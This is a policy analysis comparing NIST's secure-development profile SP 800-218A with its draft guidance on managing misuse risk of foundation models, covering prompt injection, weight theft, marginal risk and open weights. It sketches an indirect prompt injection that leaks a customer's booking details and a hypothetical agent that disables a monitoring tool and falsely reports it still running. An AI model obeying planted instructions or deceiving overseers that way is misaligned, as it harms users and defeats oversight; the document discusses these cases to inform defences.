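Prompt injection is hard to place within SP 800-218A's scope because the attack happens while a system is in use, and the profile excludes deployment and operation. Yet under PW.5.1, developers should write code that logs, analyses and validates all inputs and outputs, and that cleans up or drops any with problems. They should also encode inputs and outputs so that they can't run as unauthorised code.

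The two fit together if the dividing line is the work and not the moment of attack. Building a check into the software is development, and running the software with the check switched on is operation. Take a travel company whose assistant reads hotel websites for its customers. Someone hides instructions on one of the sites, and the assistant reveals a customer's booking details. Several parts of the defence belong to the developer:

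- including the threat in the risk model (PW.1.1)
- writing code that treats text from websites as untrusted (PW.5.1)
- trying such attacks before release (PW.8.2)

Whoever runs the service is responsible for other parts, such as deciding which booking records the assistant's account can open and who responds to an alert at night. SP 800-218A gives little help with those.

PW.5.1 has a weakness even where it applies. It gives "prompts and user data" as examples of inputs but does not mention documents or web pages that the system retrieves. Someone reading it narrowly might check what customers type but not the hotel's page, which is the route indirect prompt injection takes. The word "all" in the recommendation supports the wider reading, and developers should use that one.

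Validation is also harder here than in ordinary software. A program can reject a date in the wrong format, but instructions in plain language have no fixed format, and a hotel's page may legitimately contain sentences that look like commands. Following PW.5.1 makes the attack harder, but a developer cannot assume that the attack will fail. Limiting which records the assistant can reach would reduce the harm when a check misses something.

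### Control overlays for systems in use

NIST's planned overlays to SP 800-53 are meant to cover more of this operational side. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and security controls for developers. The project draws on SP 800-218A, the misuse draft and the 2025 edition of the taxonomy.

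NIST's (2026) outline of the predictive AI overlay, issued in January, shows how the method works. The team matches attacks in the taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53, identifies the controls an organisation should already have, and adapts the selected controls to the use case. The entry for each control would include the number of the relevant attack, providing the direct link between attack and defence that SP 800-218A lacks. The overlay covers training, deployment and maintenance, with two examples, predicting when equipment will fail and screening job applicants' résumés. Proposed controls include input validation, output filtering and continuous monitoring.

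The overlay for developers would come closest to SP 800-218A. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a mapping, to be made if resources allow, from SP 800-53 controls to the practices in SP 800-218A and the misuse draft. With that mapping, a company that already uses SP 800-53 could see which of its controls support a task such as PS.1.2.

The work is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to release a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the target for the first two volumes to the quarter ending in June 2026 and planned to finish the series in 2027. On 20 October 2026, the project page still had only the January outline and no public draft of any overlay.

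The overlay volume on predictive AI comes first, but the taxonomy does not list prompt injection among the attacks on predictive systems. The volumes for generative AI, developers and agents follow in that order. Until they appear, the travel company, like anyone else running an assistant that reads outside material, has to choose and adapt controls from SP 800-53 without an overlay.

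## Protecting a model and preventing its misuse

The attacks described so far target the AI system, but people can also use a system to harm others. SP 800-218A is about harm done to a model, such as tampering or the theft of its weights, which harms the developer. The misuse draft is mostly about harm done with a model. For example, a customer who gets a model's help to make a nerve agent endangers other people but leaves the model undamaged. Theft also makes misuse harder to prevent, because the developer can no longer monitor the model or block requests once a thief is running it.

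### The misuse draft's seven objectives

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second draft, from January 2025. Its examples of misuse include building weapons, attacking computer networks and making sexual images of children. NIST wrote it mainly for the companies that first develop dual-use foundation models, and gives them seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse risk. Before training, the developer forecasts what the model will be able to do and writes threat profiles, which describe who might misuse it, how, and with what result.
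2. Plan to manage misuse risk. The developer matches the expected abilities with safeguards and plans how it will decide on release.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary.
4. Measure misuse risk. The developer tests for dangerous abilities, and red teams (testers who play the attacker) try to get past the safeguards.
5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployment. If the remaining risk is too high, the developer considers delaying or limiting the release.
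6. Monitor and respond to misuse. This includes legal protection for outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith.
7. Disclose misuse risk management practices, for example in regular transparency reports.

As in the SSDF, the practices are grouped by goal. Only two of the twenty, 3.1 and 3.2, are about keeping people from obtaining the model. NIST acknowledges that the rest of the field is immature. Models trained to refuse harmful requests often comply when someone rewords the request, and there are few ways to test whether safeguards would work in real conditions.

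### Marginal risk

The draft applies to marginal risk, meaning the misuse risk that a model adds. In a hypothetical case, a criminal group has a 10% chance of breaking into a hospital's network with its existing tools and a 12% chance with help from a new model. The marginal risk comes from the extra two percentage points, combined with the damage a break-in would do. Under Practice 1.3, developers should consider the other tools available to attackers, the physical resources an attack needs and how well prepared society is to defend itself.

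One way to measure the difference is an uplift study, in which some participants attempt a task with the model and a control group attempts it without the model. NIST suggests choosing participants whose skills match those of the likely attacker and looking closely at the best performers, because a model may help a few people a great deal even if it barely helps the average person. A cheaper method is to compare the new model with an older one whose risks are better understood.

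The baseline for marginal risk is a weak point because it includes existing models. Ten developers could each release a slightly more capable model than the last and correctly report a small marginal risk, while the total risk grew considerably. NIST advises developers to update their estimates as conditions change, but it sets no limit on the cumulative increase.

SP 800-218A has no equivalent test. It calls for protection in proportion to risk, but stolen weights are a loss to their owner even if the thief could have downloaded a similar model for free.

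### Unauthorised access and unauthorised use

NIST distinguishes unauthorised access to a model from unauthorised use. Unauthorised access generally means breaking into a system, while unauthorised use means abusing legitimate access, for example by jailbreaking the model (getting around its safeguards) or violating the terms of service. Objective 3 covers access, and the safeguards and monitoring under Objectives 5 and 6 deal mainly with use.

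Someone with permission to use a system can still gain unauthorised access to its model. An engineer who works with the weights might take a copy home, or a customer might send thousands of queries and use the answers to reconstruct part of the model, which is known as an extraction attack. NIST deals with both cases under Objective 3, and the glossary's definition of unauthorised access includes obtaining information without permission that substantially helps someone recreate a model. Whether a person takes the model or the means to rebuild it is therefore a better test of unauthorised access than whether they were allowed into the system.

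### Where the two documents meet

Practice 3.1 is to assess the misuse risk from someone gaining unauthorised access. Its recommendations include considering how well the organisation complies with cybersecurity guidance "such as NIST Special Publication 800-53 and Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF)". Endnote 22 cites SP 800-218A, the AI profile, as the source for the SSDF, rather than the general framework. Endnote 23 repeats the citation for Practice 3.2, which is to maintain security good enough to prevent such access. The link leads to the web page for the profile's first draft, although the final version had been out for almost six months.

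The misuse draft cites SP 800-218A, but SP 800-218A does not include the draft in its reference list. The first version of the draft came out on the same day as SP 800-218A.

So a developer can use its work under SP 800-218A as evidence when estimating how likely theft is. But compliance is an imprecise measure of protection, because Booth and colleagues expect organisations to adapt the table and omit items that do not apply. Two companies could both say they follow SP 800-218A yet protect their weights very differently. Anyone relying on such a statement should ask which tasks the company carried out and request the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. Practice 3.1 also recommends considering these tests.

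On the weights themselves, the documents compare as follows:

| Question | SP 800-218A | Misuse draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the weights? | Least privilege and indirect access only; consider preventing all human access (PS.1.1) | Limit access within the organisation (3.2) |
| What about insiders? | Approval by more than one person, as one option (PS.1.3) | Assess the threat from insiders (3.1); two-party control, as one option (3.2) |
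| Which technical measures? | Encryption, hashes, signatures and machines with no network connection, as options (PS.1.3) | Protection against the removal of large amounts of data and against extraction attacks (3.2) |
| Which attackers? | Left to the developer's own risk model (PW.1.1) | Consider their motives and sophistication (3.1) |
| What if protection falls short? | Nothing on halting development | Adjust or halt development (3.2) |

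SP 800-218A is more specific about protective measures, while the misuse draft has more on how much protection a model needs. In the draft's appendix on chemical and biological misuse, NIST explains that a developer may not need the strongest security for its weights unless its threat assessment identifies sophisticated, well-resourced attackers. In the appendix on cyber misuse, NIST says developers may need to plan for attacks by nation states. PS.1.3 of SP 800-218A doesn't specify how strong the protection should be, so a developer can decide using its threat profiles from Objective 1 of the misuse draft.

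The last row of the table shows the largest difference. Some models are safe to offer only while their weights stay secret, because the developer depends on controlling who uses them and on blocking dangerous requests. Under Practice 3.2, a company should develop such a model only when it has sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorised access. If the company learns that this risk has risen, it should adjust or halt development until the risk is under control. The closest advice in SP 800-218A is RV.2.2, which covers when to stop using a model but would not keep a company from training one it cannot protect.

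NIST does not define how much reduction is sufficient, so the developer has to judge. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked NIST to recommend that companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure it. Otherwise, a company could set its limit after seeing the results and choose one it has already met.

### Theft, a harmful request and open weights

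The first case is an intruder copying the weights of a closed model, and both documents apply to it. The measures under PS.1.1 and PS.1.3 may prevent the theft, and monitoring under PO.5.3 may reveal it. Under Practice 3.1, the developer should already have estimated how much misuse the theft could lead to. Neither document offers much help once the weights have been copied, because the thief can run the model where the developer cannot see it and can fine-tune it on dangerous material that the developer had kept out of the training data.

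Practice 7.3 calls for developers to disclose incidents of misuse. If a company's model weights were stolen, it might have nothing to report under this practice until someone used the weights to do harm. The Center for AI Policy asked NIST to add security incidents. Reporting these would give an earlier warning to other developers, who may face the same intruder.

A model's test results can be worth stealing, as well as its weights. A developer that tests its model's biological abilities may have a record of which dangerous tasks the model performs well. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) asks NIST to state that appropriate cybersecurity standards should protect sensitive findings that developers withhold from the public. SP 800-218A does not clearly cover these findings, because PS.1.2 protects the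 data used for testing but doesn't mention the results.

Suppose a paying customer gets step-by-step help from the model with an attack on a water company. This is unauthorised use, not theft or tampering, so the misuse draft is the main guide. Under it, the developer should have tested its safeguards with a red team (4.2), put proportionate safeguards in place (5.1), watched for misuse (6.1) and planned its response (6.2).

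How far SP 800-218A applies depends on how the customer got the help. If the model answered a plain request, it may have no security vulnerability. If the customer used a jailbreak, the attack taxonomy counts that as an attack on the system, and the developer can treat the weakness as a vulnerability to analyse and fix under RV.2.1 and RV.2.2. The logs that SP 800-218A recommends would help in either case, but a team searching them for malicious code might not notice a question about water pumps.

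Those logs raise a privacy problem. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) warned in its comment on the second draft that looking for misuse does not justify indiscriminate access to users' conversations, which may contain very sensitive information. It recommended techniques that show developers only anonymous, aggregated data. The misuse draft already says to maintain users' privacy while monitoring. The objection applies more strongly to SP 800-218A, where RV.1.1 recommends logging and analysing all inputs and outputs without mentioning privacy.

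A developer may publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Both documents allow for this. PS.1.3 recommends monitoring confidentiality "for closed models only", and the title of Objective 3 includes the words "if necessary". The hashes and signatures in PS.2.1 can help people who download the model spot an altered copy posted under the developer's name.

SP 800-218A has no advice on whether to publish a model's weights. The misuse draft treats this as a deployment decision, under Objective 5. NIST suggests offering a model through a controlled online service first, to learn how people use it, and warns that developers can do little to withdraw weights once they are widely available. Developers also cannot see what people do with their own copies, so they have to monitor use through the platforms that host the model, news reports and users who come forward.

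### The dispute over open weights

The treatment of open models was one of the main complaints about the first draft. TechFreedom, a technology policy group, objected in *NIST Draft Guidance Inherently Hostile to Open Source AI Models*. It wanted NIST, at the least, to reissue the guidance and specify which practices apply to open models and which to closed ones. In its full comment, TechFreedom (2024) cited a July 2024 report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, found too little evidence on the marginal risks and benefits of open weights to conclude definitively that restrictions were warranted. The AI Alliance, whose members include companies and universities that favour open AI development, also responded to the first draft.

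NIST moved some way towards them. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, its announcement of the second draft, lists changes that include more emphasis on marginal risk and more support for developers of open models. The second draft introduces marginal risk by citing the same report that TechFreedom cited. The AI Alliance says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

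However, NIST did not separate the practices for open models from those for closed ones, so developers still have to work out what "if necessary" means in their case. In its comment on the second draft, the Center for AI Policy asked for an appendix with examples of deployment at different levels of access and openness. It was more worried about misuse than TechFreedom was, but both wanted NIST to be clearer about what each kind of release requires.

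### When nobody intends the harm

The definition of a dual-use foundation model includes evading human control through deception among its dangerous abilities. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to test its software. No one has tampered with the agent or asked it for anything harmful, but it switches off a monitoring tool that slows it down and then reports that the tool is still running.

Neither document directly addresses this case. SP 800-218A is limited to cybersecurity, and this case involves no attacker. Some of its tasks would still help. Monitoring under PO.5.3 might detect the change, and RV.2.2 provides for withdrawing the model, but no task is specifically about testing whether a model deceives its developers. The misuse draft covers deliberate misuse, and a footnote excludes accidental harms to public safety. Although the definition it uses includes evading human control, the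 draft covers that ability only where a person sets out to exploit it.

NIST refers readers to the AI RMF and the Generative AI Profile for risks outside the draft's scope. The AI RMF covers the agent's behaviour in general terms, through its safety characteristic and Manage 2.4, which deals with switching systems off. The profile's twelve risks do not include loss of human control. The closest is human-AI configuration, which is mostly about people trusting a system too much. A developer who follows both documents would be ready to shut the agent down, but would find little guidance on detecting the deception beforehand.

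People who commented on the second draft disagreed about what NIST should do:

- CDT accepted the narrow scope, because one document can't cover every risk. It urged developers to keep working on the excluded risks, using the AI RMF and the profile.
- The Center for AI Policy also thought the focus on misuse appropriate, but wanted a companion document on technical risks such as misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and loss of control.
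- In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), this think tank proposed adding to the draft itself the idea that an AI model can be an insider threat. It had in mind agents that drift from their intended task and perhaps work together to bypass controls.
- The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was concerned with accidents by well-meaning users, such as a scientist who follows a model's instructions for a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic. It wanted the appendix on chemical and biological misuse, which mentions unintentional harm in one sentence, to give it more weight.

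CDT's answer works better for bias, where the existing guidance is detailed, than for loss of control. The insider proposal would be the easiest to adopt because companies already limit what employees can access and record what they do, and they could apply the same controls to an agent. These controls would not detect a model that gives misleading answers while staying within its permissions, so the companion document would still be needed.

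### What became of the draft

NIST released the second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, and took comments until 15 March. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page last updated on 17 January 2025, lists it as a second public draft. There is no sign of a final version or a withdrawal notice. The draft was still in use in October 2026, when the team writing NIST's control overlays for AI systems counted it among its sources.

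The institute that wrote the misuse draft has been renamed twice. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name used in NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a fact sheet from that month. Its current name is the title of its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its stated work includes testing commercial models, under voluntary agreements with developers, for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These risks overlap with the draft's main concerns, but the page does not mention the draft. The centre also assesses foreign AI systems and opposes foreign regulation of American technology that it considers burdensome.

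NIST's newer guidance is mostly about measurement, the subject of Objective 4. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft about testing language models with standard sets of tasks. On 24 November 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* opened for comment a draft about measuring how much a model adds to what people can do, which is the evidence a marginal-risk assessment needs.

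The centre has therefore developed parts of the misuse draft's subject but has not finished the overall framework. A developer can still use the second draft, dated January 2025, for planning. A buyer citing it in a contract should name that draft and list the expected practices, because "compliance with AI 800-1" has no settled meaning without a final text.
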